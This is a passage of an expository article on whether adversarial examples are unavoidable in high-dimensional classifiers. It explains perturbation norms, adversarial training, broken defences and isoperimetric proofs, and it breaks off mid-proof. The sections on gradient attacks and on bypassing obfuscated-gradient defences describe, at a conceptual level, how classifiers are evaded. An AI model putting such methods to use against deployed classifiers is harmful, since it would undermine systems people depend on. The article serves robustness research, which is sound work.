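# Are adversarial examples inevitable in high-dimensional classifiers? The theoretical arguments and where they hold

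## What adversarial examples are and what "inevitable" can mean

An adversarial example is an input that is very close to a normal one but that a machine-learning classifier labels wrongly. The best-known cases are photographs. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, shows a picture of a peacock that a neural network labels correctly and a seemingly identical copy that the same network labels "scorpion". Researchers have known of the effect in neural networks since 2013. They have proposed many defences, most of which other researchers soon broke, and some theorists have responded by trying to prove that such inputs must exist. Their theorems concern distances and regions in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

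### Images as points, attacks as short moves

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so it corresponds to a single point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. If every value runs from 0 to 1, the possible images fill a cube in that space. A classifier labels each point of the cube, dividing it into regions, one per label, separated by decision boundaries. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) set up the problem this way in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*. To change an image's label, an attacker has to move its point across a boundary.

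There are several ways to measure the length of the move. Suppose an attacker changes an image's pixel values from (0.20, 0.50, 0.70) to (0.23, 0.46, 0.70). The absolute differences are 0.03, 0.04 and 0. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one value, here 0.04. The ℓ0 distance is the number of values changed, here 2.

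With thousands of dimensions, these measures can differ greatly. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.031 (8 steps on a 256-step brightness scale) gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 but an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a smaller ℓ2 distance of 1, but the largest possible ℓ∞ distance. For comparison, the largest possible ℓ2 distance, the cube's longest diagonal, is about 55.

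The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured in the chosen way. It stands in for a change too small to matter. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe robustness within such a budget as necessary but not sufficient for security, since a classifier that fails on tiny pixel changes is clearly not robust, but one that withstands them may still fail on a rotated image or one with a sticker in it.

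Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. If a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 images right and an attack then succeeds on 400 of those, robust accuracy is at most 55%, because a better attack might succeed on more. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst input. The measured robust accuracy therefore depends heavily on the quality of the attack, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, a benchmark for identifying which attack implementations come closest to a model's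 true worst case.

### Three definitions

"Labels wrongly" can mean more than one thing, because a slightly changed input has its own true label, which may differ from the original's. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the literature into three definitions in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. In what follows, x is the original input, x′ is the changed one, h is the classifier's label and c is the true label.

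| Definition | x′ is an adversarial example if | Can a perfect classifier have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x): the classifier's answer changes | Yes |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′): the answer is wrong for the new input | No |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x): the answer differs from the original's true label | Yes |

All three definitions identify the same inputs when the classifier labels the original correctly and the small change does not change the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, argue that both conditions almost always hold for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, so the definitions nearly coincide in practice. Experiments generally use the corrupted-instance definition because researchers don't relabel the altered images.

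The choice of definition matters more in proofs. Suppose the true label switches from "short" to "tall" at exactly 180 cm, and a classifier switches at the same point. Adding 0.2 cm to a person of 179.9 cm changes the classifier's answer, and the new answer is correct. This classifier has no adversarial examples at any budget under the error-region definition, but the changed input counts as one under the other two. A theorem that uses the error-region definition can therefore apply only to classifiers that make some mistakes. Shafahi and colleagues compare the new label with the original input's class, and their result also covers perfect classifiers.

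The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction, so that a fragile classifier looks robust. Diochnos and colleagues showed this for random strings of bits and rules of the form "answer yes if all of these bits are 1". Suppose the true rule depends on 2 bits and the learned rule requires those 2 and 18 more. On a random string the learned rule almost always gives "no", and changing that to "yes" takes about 10 bit flips on average, so the rule is hard to attack under the prediction-change definition. But an attacker can instead set the 2 bits in the true rule to 1. The true answer becomes "yes" while the learned rule still gives "no", which puts the input in the error region after at most 3 flips.

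### The 2013 discovery

Researchers studied deliberate evasion before the term "adversarial example" existed. Those working on spam filters had done so by 2004 and 2005, according to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023). Two papers from 2013 extended the study of evasion to the kind of classifier in use today.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used the gradient of a classifier's score to find the small changes to an input that lower the score fastest. They first made a simple classifier read a handwritten 3 as a 7. They then attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, allowing the attacker only to add keywords, since removing content tends to break a file. Between 5 and 10 additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear detector. Neural networks at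 first seemed much harder to evade, because their score was nearly flat around many of the malicious files and the search had no slope to follow. The search started moving again when the team added a term that pulled it towards typical harmless files. The apparent robustness had therefore come largely from a weak attack, a pattern that recurred later.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make an image network output a label of their choosing, and found a barely visible one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. On handwritten digits, perturbations with an average size of about 0.06 per pixel brought accuracy to zero, while random noise some sixteen times larger still left about half the digits correctly labelled. Many of the examples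 also fooled networks with a different structure or networks trained on different images, though the share of altered digits that fooled a second network ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

### Adversarial training and the run of broken defences

The obvious remedy, called adversarial training, is to add such inputs to the training data with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues had tried a version of this, but each example required a slow optimisation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a faster method that computes the gradient of the network's training loss with respect to the input, then moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, in a single step. On handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, training on these inputs cut the error rate under the same attack from 89.4% to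 17.9%. But attacks that took several smaller steps soon defeated networks trained this way.

Mądry and colleagues then wrote down what a defender should actually be minimising. With θ for the network's parameters, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss on an input whose correct label is y, the problem is

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Training alternates between the attacker's problem, the inner maximum, and the defender's, the outer minimum. For each batch of images, an iterative attack takes repeated gradient steps, returning to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. Training then updates the network's parameters on the resulting images. If the loss is small at the inner maximum, no permitted perturbation can fool the network on those inputs. But the iterative attack only approximates that maximum. Their best networks kept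 more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under the strongest attacks they ran, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour photographs.

Other defences did worse. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, for instance by passing the image through a clean-up step that has no derivative. Such a step returns nearly the same image it receives, so the attacker can run it as normal and then compute the gradient as if the step were absent. This and related techniques defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues' version still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

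*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that attacks tailored to individual defences have broken more than 50 defences published at top venues. Rando and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations largely unsolved after a decade of work. Repeated failures like these led Shafahi and colleagues to ask whether adversarial examples are inevitable. The failures can't answer that question, because a defence that works could still exist. Athalye and colleagues also note that an attacker needs only one method that succeeds, while a defender has to show that none can.

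### What "inevitable" can cover

The broadest version of the claim, that every classifier is vulnerable, is false if taken literally, because a classifier that labels every input "cat" never changes its answer. Theorems of this type cover that case by counting ordinary mistakes too. For example, Shafahi and colleagues show that a random input from a suitable class very probably either gets the wrong label already or has an adversarial example nearby.

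A weaker claim is that every *accurate* classifier is vulnerable, which allows for a robust classifier with lower standard accuracy. Other claims cover only classifiers with a given architecture, or those that a given training method produces. For example, Bastounis and colleagues describe a construction in which any accurate network of a certain size is unstable, while a larger network for the same data is both accurate and stable. An engineer could respond to that theorem by building the larger network, but no choice of network would help if the theorem covered every classifier.

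The claim that adversarial examples exist is separate from the claim that an attacker can find them. Bastounis and colleagues call the first inevitability and the second computability. Diochnos and colleagues stress that their definitions concern only existence, and that finding an adversarial example might be computationally infeasible. Cryptography relies on the same distinction, because the key to a message exists but is hard to find. In practice, attackers have usually been able to find adversarial examples for image classifiers by using gradients, which take little computation. For convolutional networks with random weights, earlier work had proved only that adversarial examples exist. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved that, under mild conditions, a single gradient step finds one with probability at least 0.95.

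Every such claim also depends on the perturbation budget ε and on some assumption about the data or the classifier. If ε is large enough, an attacker can trivially change the classifier's output by replacing an image of a cat with one of a dog.

The arguments in the literature fall into three families. Geometric arguments apply to every classifier, or every one that makes some errors. According to them, when data spread widely through a high-dimensional space, most inputs lie close to a decision boundary or a misclassified input. Accuracy-based arguments apply to accurate classifiers. According to these, the best way to label normal inputs for some kinds of data relies on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. Network-based arguments apply to particular architectures or training methods, so some other classifier might be robust on the same data.

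### The fixed defender

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates a predictive model's training stage, when an algorithm fits the model to data, from its deployment stage, when the model labels new inputs. Adversarial examples belong to the deployment stage. Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning.

A fixed defender is a learned classifier whose parameters are set before the attacker chooses an input and do not change in response. Mądry and colleagues' formula follows this order, with the defender picking θ first and the attacker picking δ knowing θ. In the usual worst case, which NIST calls a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. Keeping the system secret can add little protection. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute detector on just 100 files, using the real detector's answers as labels, and attacks designed against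 the substitute got past the real one almost as often as attacks made with full knowledge. A company that retrains its model after each successful attack is a fixed defender only between updates.

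## Why most points in a high-dimensional space lie near a decision boundary

Bastounis and colleagues introduce the geometric argument with a simple classification problem. Inputs are uniformly random points on the unit sphere, the set of points at distance 1 from the origin in n-dimensional space. An input belongs to class A if its first coordinate, x₁, is positive and to class B if x₁ is negative. If the first axis points to the north pole, class A is the northern hemisphere, class B is the southern one, and the true decision boundary is the equator.

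The squared coordinates of any point on the unit sphere add up to 1. All n coordinates have the same distribution, so each squared coordinate averages 1/n. Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability, limits how often x₁² can be much larger than that: a quantity that is never negative reaches a level a with probability at most its average divided by a. Setting a = 1/√n gives

probability that |x₁| ≥ 1/n^(1/4) is at most 1/√n.

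For n = 3,072, the number of values in a 32×32 colour image, at least 98.2% of points therefore have a first coordinate between −0.134 and 0.134.

Markov's inequality gives only a loose bound, and the actual concentration near the equator is stronger. As Gilmer, Metz and colleagues note in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), a single coordinate in high dimensions closely follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. For n = 3,072, the standard deviation is 0.018, so about 95% of points lie within 0.035 of the equator. On an ordinary globe, where n = 3, only 3.5% of the surface lies that close. A typical input in 3,072 dimensions can therefore change class by moving about 0.018, while two random inputs are about 1.4 apart.

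The move has to go in the right direction, though. A random step of length 0.1 changes x₁ by only about 0.1 × 0.018 = 0.0018, a tenth of what a typical input needs to cross the equator, because nearly all of the step runs parallel to the equator. Random noise therefore rarely changes an input's class, even though a much shorter step chosen by an attacker would. Bastounis and colleagues point out that researchers see the same contrast in real networks, and that testing with random noise is therefore not enough.

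### The isoperimetric inequality

The hemisphere example has one simple boundary, but a learned classifier might divide the sphere in any way, including with winding boundaries or regions in many separate pieces. To cover every case, the theorems measure how quickly a set grows when it is thickened.

The ε-expansion of a set is the set together with every point within distance ε of it. On a globe of radius 1, the 0.1-expansion of the southern hemisphere adds a strip 0.1 wide north of the equator and covers 55% of the surface, up from 50%. For a classifier, the useful set to expand is all the inputs it does *not* label as class c. The ε-expansion contains those inputs and every input that an attacker can move into the set by changing it by at most ε.

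An isoperimetric inequality gives the smallest possible ε-expansion of a set of given size. In the classical version, a round body has the least surface area of all bodies with a given volume in ordinary space, and it also gains the least volume when thickened. Paul Lévy found that, of all subsets covering a given share of a sphere, a spherical cap (all the points within some distance of a pole) has the smallest ε-expansion. Ball, in his lecture notes *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (1997), calls this a good deal harder to prove than the classical version. A hemisphere is a cap that covers exactly half the sphere, so any set that covers at least half has an ε-expansion at least as large as a hemisphere's.

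That leaves the size of a hemisphere's expansion, which Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere*, bound with some elementary calculus. Distances here run along the surface, so the pole is π/2 from the equator. The part of the sphere that the expansion fails to reach is a cap around the far pole with radius r = π/2 − ε. The points at distance θ from that pole form a smaller sphere of radius sin θ and dimension n − 2, so the cap's share of the whole is

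v(r) = constant × ∫₀^r sin^(n−2) θ dθ.

A similar integral has a simple value:

sin^(n−1) r = (n − 1) ∫₀^r sin^(n−2) θ · cos θ dθ.

Dividing the second by the first gives, up to a constant, a weighted average of cos θ over the cap. Since cos θ falls as θ grows, a larger cap has a lower average. The ratio v(r)/sin^(n−1) r therefore rises with r, and its highest value is at r = π/2, where the cap is a hemisphere and the ratio is ½. So v(r) is at most ½ sin^(n−1) r, which equals ½ cos^(n−1) ε. Finally, cos ε is never more than exp(−ε²/2) in this range, so the unreached share is at most

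½ exp(−(n−1)ε²/2).

The bound is small in high dimensions because the cosine is raised to the power n − 1. The cosine of 0.1 is about 0.995, but raised to the power 3,071 it is about 2 in ten million. Aubrun and colleagues use a longer argument to improve the bound slightly to ½ exp(−nε²/2) for every n above 2.

Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all the probability lies close to any set that is not tiny. Ball also describes it in terms of functions. Suppose a function on the sphere has a Lipschitz constant of 1, meaning that its values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between them. Its values at opposite poles could differ by as much as 2, yet it stays within ε of its median on all but a fraction of at most 2 exp(−nε²/2) of the sphere, so it is nearly constant. If a classifier chooses between two labels by the sign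 of such a function, and each label gets half the sphere, the median is zero and almost every input has a score close to zero.

### The theorem for the sphere

Shafahi and colleagues applied the inequality to classifiers. Their inputs lie on the unit sphere, and each class has its own probability density. The classifier can be any function that divides the sphere into one region per label. They pick a class c whose region covers at most half the sphere, a condition that at most one class can fail. They define V as the highest value of that class's density relative to the uniform density on the sphere. V is larger for more tightly clustered classes. A class spread evenly over the whole sphere has V = 1, and one spread evenly over a hemisphere has V = 2.

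Then, with probability at least

1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2),

a random input from class c either already gets the wrong label or has an adversarial example within distance ε. The proof takes five steps.

1. Let R be the region that the classifier labels c. Everything outside R covers at least half the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of everything outside R is at least as large as the ε-expansion of a hemisphere. It therefore covers at least 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
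3. Call an input from class c safe if the classifier labels it correctly and no move of length ε or less changes that label. A safe input has to lie outside this expansion, so the safe inputs occupy at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
4. The density of class c is nowhere more than V times the even density. The probability that a random input from the class is safe is therefore at most V times the share in step 3.
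5. Subtracting that probability from 1 gives the result.

The constant √(π/8), about 0.63, comes from a 1986 book by Vitali Milman and Gideon Schechtman. Aubrun and colleagues quote the book's bound with n − 2 in the exponent for a sphere in n dimensions, whereas Shafahi and colleagues have n − 1. Despite this slip, the version with n − 1 is true, because the sharper bound of 2024 implies it.

For n = 3,072, ε = 0.1 and V = 1, the exponent is −3,071 × 0.01 / 2 = −15.36, and exp(−15.36) is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying by 0.63 gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. So all but about 1.3 in ten million inputs are misclassified or have an adversarial example within 0.1, a tenth of the sphere's radius.

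The case V = 1 makes the theorem look a little stronger than it is. A class with V = 1 covers the whole sphere evenly, but the region the classifier assigns to it covers at most half, so at least half of its inputs are misclassified. The two hemispheres are a fairer test. There V = 2 and a classifier can label every input correctly, but the theorem still implies that at most 2.7 in ten million inputs are both classified correctly and free of nearby adversarial examples.

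The budget needed shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For the two hemispheres, the theorem guarantees that 99% of inputs are misclassified or vulnerable at a budget of 0.31 in 100 dimensions, 0.056 in 3,072 dimensions, and 0.008 in 150,528 dimensions, the size of a 224×224 colour image.

The theorem measures distance along the surface, but it also holds for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distance, since neither is longer than the path along the surface. The ℓ∞ version is weaker than it looks because the coordinates of a point on the unit sphere are typically only about 0.018 in size when n = 3,072. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 therefore lets the attacker change each coordinate by more than five times its usual size.

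### The theorem for images in a cube

Images lie in a cube rather than on a sphere, so Shafahi and colleagues needed a second theorem. The cube has no single shape that corresponds to the hemisphere, because the set with the smallest expansion, if one exists, depends on both its volume and ε. They avoided the problem by starting from random points whose coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For such points, the sets that expand least for a given probability are known to be half-spaces, the sets on one side of a flat boundary. If a set has probability ½ or more, the probability that a point lies outside its expansion by a distance t is at most 1 − Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

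The next step moves this result to the cube. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a normal point produces a point spread evenly over the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), about 0.4, so two points in the cube are at most 0.4 times as far apart as the normal points they came from. A move of ε in the cube therefore reaches at least as much as a move of √(2π)·ε among the normal points. If everything outside a class's region fills at least half the cube, its ε-expansion misses at most

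1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε) ≤ exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

where the inequality is a standard bound on the tail of the normal distribution.

The rest of the proof is the same as on the sphere. Let U be the peak density of the class, which is 1 for a class spread evenly over the cube because the cube has volume 1. For ℓ2 distance, a random input from the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example with probability at least

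1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The theorem as printed has 2π instead of π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note the misprint in their 2026 paper and derive the correct form from the original proof. The misprint seems to come from the proof's last step, where the printed tail bound has exp(−x²) instead of exp(−x²/2).

With ε = 1 and U = 1, the correct formula gives exp(−π)/(2π) = 0.0432/6.283 = 0.0069, so at least 99.3% of inputs are misclassified or vulnerable. The printed formula would give 99.97%. In a 32×32 colour image, an ℓ2 distance of 1 spread over all 3,072 values is a root-mean-square change of 1/√3,072 = 0.018, or about 4.6 of the 255 brightness steps.

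As on the sphere, U = 1 implies a great many ordinary mistakes. If ten classes each filled a separate tenth of the cube evenly, U would be 10 and the guarantee at ε = 1 would fall to 93%. Raising ε to 1.5, or 6.9/255 per value, would bring it back above 99.9%.

The dimension n does not appear in the bound, which looks odd for a theorem about high dimensions. It enters through the size of the cube. The longest diagonal has length √n, so a fixed ε becomes smaller and smaller relative to the distances between images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues make this visible by writing the bound in terms of the mean-square change per value, γ = ε²/n:

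1 − U · exp(−πnγ)/(2π√(nγ)).

For fixed γ and U, this tends to 1 as n grows. In a 224×224 colour image, ε = 1 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.66/255, which is less than one brightness step.

Suppose a classifier calls a 32×32 colour image "bright" if its average value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. Suppose also that every value in the image is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, so that the images look like television static. The average of 3,072 such values varies very little, with a standard deviation of 0.0052, so almost every image is about equally bright and lies close to the boundary. Moving every value by 0.0052, or 1.3/255, towards the other class is enough to change the class of a typical image. The total change is an ℓ2 distance of 0.29.

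Shafahi and colleagues also prove a weaker statement, which guarantees only that *some* input in the class has an adversarial example. Here they expand the class itself by ε. If the expanded class fills more than half the cube, and the classifier assigns the class's label to less than half, some input in the class must lie within ε of a point with another label. The class only needs a volume of at least ½ exp(−πε²), which is about 2 × 10⁻¹³⁷ at ε = 10. In high dimensions, however, even a wide region can have less volume than that. A smaller cube inside a 3,072-dimensional one needs sides of about 0.90 to reach it, so the guarantee would not apply to a class confined to a cube with sides of 0.85.

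### Small changes to every value, large changes to a few

Most experiments limit the attacker by ℓ∞ distance, often to 8/255, or about 0.031. With ε = 0.031, the theorem for the cube gives a lower bound of 1 − 5.06 × U, which is negative, so any classifier satisfies it.

The proof replaces the ℓ∞ budget of ε with an ℓ2 budget of ε. This is valid because any change with an ℓ2 length of at most ε also changes each value by at most ε. But the ℓ∞ budget allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.7, and the proof considers only those up to 0.031.

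A better proof could not strengthen the ℓ∞ bound much, because some classifiers resist ℓ∞ attacks on data spread evenly over the cube. For example, a classifier might answer A if one particular value in the image is above 0.5 and B otherwise. If that is also the correct rule, an attacker who can move each value by 0.031 changes the answer only when that one value is within 0.031 of 0.5, which is true of 6.3% of images. When Φ is used directly instead of the simplified tail bound, the theorem guarantees almost exactly the same percentage. Shafahi and colleagues say that sets of this kind nearly match their bound.

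The bright-or-dark classifier, by contrast, can be attacked successfully on practically every image, because an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 is six standard deviations of an image's average value. Both classifiers are correct for their own version of the problem, and both classify the same evenly spread images. A theorem that covers every classifier can't guarantee more vulnerability than the most robust one has. At this budget, a classifier's vulnerability depends on whether it adds up weak evidence from thousands of values or relies on a few strong ones.

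The guarantee is somewhat stronger for a class that occupies a small region. Shafahi and colleagues use the example of ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 categories, so at least one category must occupy at most a thousandth of the cube. If a class's inputs were spread evenly over such a region, the direct form of the bound would guarantee that about 23% of them are vulnerable to perturbations of size 8/255.

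Under ℓ0 distance, the attacker may change only a limited number of values, but by any amount. The theorem for the cube fails completely here, so Shafahi and colleagues proved another using a method of Michel Talagrand. Let A be everything outside the class's region, and let d(x) be the smallest number of values that must change to move an image x into A. The proof has three stages.

First, induction on the number of dimensions gives a limit on how large d(x) can be on average, in an exponential sense: for any positive t, the average of exp(t·d(x)) over the cube is at most exp(nt²/4) divided by the volume of A. Second, Markov's inequality turns this average into a statement about individual images. The share of images that need more than k changes is at most exp(nt²/4 − tk) divided by the volume of A. Third, t = 2k/n makes this as small as possible, leaving exp(−k²/n) divided by the volume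 of A. Since A fills at least half the cube, a random input from the class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example that changes at most k values, with probability at least

1 − 2U · exp(−k²/n).

The guarantee depends on k and n through k²/n, so the attacker needs to change on the order of √n values. For n = 3,072 and U = 1, changing 128 values, about 4%, is enough for a 99% guarantee. For a 224×224 colour image, the figure is 893 values, or 0.6%. A simple classifier shows where the square root comes from. It labels an image by whether more than half of its values are above 0.5. In a random image, the number of values above 0.5 typically differs from n/2 by about √n/2, which is 28 when n = 3,072, so switching about 28 values usually changes the label.

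### Forcing a chosen label

An attacker may want a particular wrong label, such as "scorpion" for a picture of a peacock. The theorems above don't cover this case, because they expand the set of all points outside the correct region, and that set fills at least half the cube. The region for one chosen label may be much smaller.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to such targeted attacks. They assume that every label's region has at least some minimum volume V₀ (unrelated to the density V above) that does not shrink as the dimension grows. The proof expands the target region twice. The first expansion, by a distance of just over

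ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π),

brings the region up to half the cube. If it didn't, the part still out of reach would fill more than half the cube, and its own expansion by ε₀ would miss less than V₀. But the target region lies entirely in that missed part and has a volume of at least V₀, which is a contradiction. The second expansion, by ε, starts from half the cube and leaves out at most exp(−πε²). So with probability at least 1 − U · exp(−πε²), a random input from the original class either already has the target label or can reach it within a distance of ε + ε₀.

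The extra distance ε₀ is the same in every dimension. With ten regions of equal size, it is about 0.86. For a 32×32 colour image and ε = 1, adding this distance raises the root-mean-square change from 4.6/255 to 8.6/255. In a 224×224 image, the same 4.6/255 corresponds to ε = 7, so the extra 0.86 adds only 12%. If the change per value stays fixed as the dimension grows, the extra distance needed to choose the label becomes negligible relative to ε.

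The assumption about V₀ may not hold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier with a fixed number of classes must assign each class a sizable part of the cube, provided that each class occupies a region of reasonable size. But accuracy depends only on the inputs that occur, and most points in the cube look like static. A classifier could label nearly all the static as one class and still be accurate on photographs. If a region's volume shrinks exponentially with n, ε₀ grows like √n, and the relative size of the perturbation needed for a targeted attack no longer shrinks to zero.

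They also compared targeted and untargeted attacks on three image collections: 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 30 kinds of food, and pictures labeled by which of 10 AI image generators made them. They scaled each collection to four resolutions, trained separate networks for each, and attacked the most robust network with small gradient steps. The table shows how many times larger the mean-square change had to be for a targeted attack than for an untargeted one, when both succeeded on 90% of images. The targeted figure is an average over all target labels.

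| Image collection | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| Food | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| AI-generated pictures | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |

A ratio of 2.25 in mean-square change is a ratio of 1.5 in distance, so choosing the label required a fairly small increase in distance. For the hardest target label at 400×400, the mean-square ratios were 3.15, 4.41 and 6.48. The first two collections broadly follow the predicted decline, but the third does not. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the perturbations there had become too small for the ratio to be numerically reliable. The most robust network for that collection also had a different design at 64×64, 256×256 and 400×400, so its results partly reflect differences between networks. These figures can't confirm the theorem, because the same paper finds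 that real image classes cluster too tightly for the theorem's guarantee to apply.

### When the true label changes too

All of these theorems use what Diochnos and colleagues call the corrupted-instance definition, so a small change to an input that makes the classifier assign another label counts as an adversarial example even if the new label is correct. A small change that moves the input into a "don't know" region also counts, and Shafahi and colleagues remark that an attacker could still do damage that way.

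On the sphere with two hemispheres, whether the correct classifier has adversarial examples depends on the choice of definition. A short move can take nearly every input across the equator, so the classifier counts as vulnerable almost everywhere under one definition, but it has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition. The same holds for the bright-or-dark classifier. On evenly spread data, then, the theorems describe how close the classes are to each other. No training method could remove that closeness, and it isn't a mistake by the classifier. Other theorems use the same geometry to derive genuine errors, but they start from a classifier that already makes some.

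Photographs seem to be different, since an invisible change to a picture of a peacock leaves it a picture of a peacock. Suppose the classifier is people's labels, and that no ℓ2 change of 1 or less alters them. This classifier makes no mistakes and has no adversarial examples at that budget, so the cube theorem's lower bound must be zero or less for every class that fills at most half the cube. That requires U · exp(−π)/(2π) ≥ 1, so U must be at least 145. If people's labels also withstand every change of up to 2, or 9.2/255 per value in a 32×32 image, U must be at least 3.6 million. Whenever the true labels are stable under small changes, the data must therefore be far from evenly spread, and the theorem does not rule out a robust classifier at that budget.

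## Why a small error rate puts most inputs near an error

A second group of geometric theorems uses the error-region definition and starts from a classifier that makes some mistakes. The probability that an input falls in the error region is the ordinary error rate, μ. The region's ε-expansion contains every input that an attacker with budget ε can move into the error region. In high dimensions, this expansion can contain nearly all inputs even when μ is small.

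Normally distributed data give the simplest example. Suppose an input has 3,072 coordinates, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, so that its typical length is √3,072, or about 55. Suppose also that a classifier errs on 1% of inputs. These errors could fill the half-space where the first coordinate is above 2.33, which has a probability of 1%. Half of all inputs have a first coordinate above 0, so half lie within 2.33 of that region. As in the proof for the cube, no other region with the same probability has a smaller share of inputs within a given distance of it. At least half of all inputs therefore lie within 2.33 of an error for any classifier with this error rate. That distance is about 4% of a typical input's length. At least 99% of inputs lie within 4.65 of an error.

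If a classifier has error rate μ, the share of inputs within distance t of an error is at least Φ(t + Φ⁻¹(μ)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This bound reaches one half when t = −Φ⁻¹(μ), which is 2.33 for an error rate of 1% and 4.75 for one in a million. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 10,000 therefore only roughly doubles the distance within which at least half of all inputs have an error, and the larger distance is still only 9% of the typical length of an input.

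### Two concentric spheres

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues tested a bound of this kind on an artificial problem. Each input has 500 coordinates and lies on one of two spheres centred on the origin, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to identify which sphere the input lies on. Checking whether the input's length exceeds 1.15 always gives the right answer.

*Adversarial Spheres* trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million new ones. It then ran an attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, which kept the true label the same. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the paper repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

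Of all error regions with probability μ on a sphere, a cap is the farthest from a random point on average. Its average distance is about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n, so no classifier with error rate μ can do better than this. For n = 500, the limit is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.21 at one in a million. Gilmer and colleagues tested how close networks come to this limit by training 60 of them, using three designs, five amounts of training data and four runs of each combination. The largest design had 29 million parameters. At several moments during training, they estimated the error rate from a million points and the average distance to an error by attacking 100 points. Many networks later became too accurate for a million points to be enough to estimate their error rate, but all the networks they could plot were close to the limit. On this problem, the networks were about as robust as their error rates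 allowed, and the only way to make them much more robust was to reduce those error rates.

Conversely, most errors lie close to a correctly classified point. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that nothing distinguishes an adversarial example on the spheres from an ordinary error, so a defender can't detect one by looking for a special property.

One of the three designs is simple enough to show how a network can be almost perfect and still vulnerable. After a rotation of the coordinates, it answers "outer" whenever

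a₁z₁² + a₂z₂² + … + a₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1.

The classifier makes no errors exactly when every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, even though most of its coefficients were outside that range. (The paper gives the number outside the range once as 325 and once as 394, with estimated error rates of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹ respectively.) On a typical point no coordinate dominates, so the coefficients that are too large and those that are too small average out. An attacker shifts the point towards the coordinates whose coefficients are too large, so that they no longer average out.

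### Lévy families

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument to any space with concentration of measure, even if the sets that expand least are unknown. It uses the concentration function α(b), the largest share of the space that can lie more than b away from a set of probability at least ½. The proof expands the error region twice.

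1. Suppose μ is larger than α(b₁). Then expanding the error region by b₁ covers more than half the space. If it didn't, the points still out of reach would make up at least half, and their own expansion by b₁ would miss at most α(b₁). That is less than μ, so the expansion would have to include some errors. But the points in question are by definition farther than b₁ from every error.
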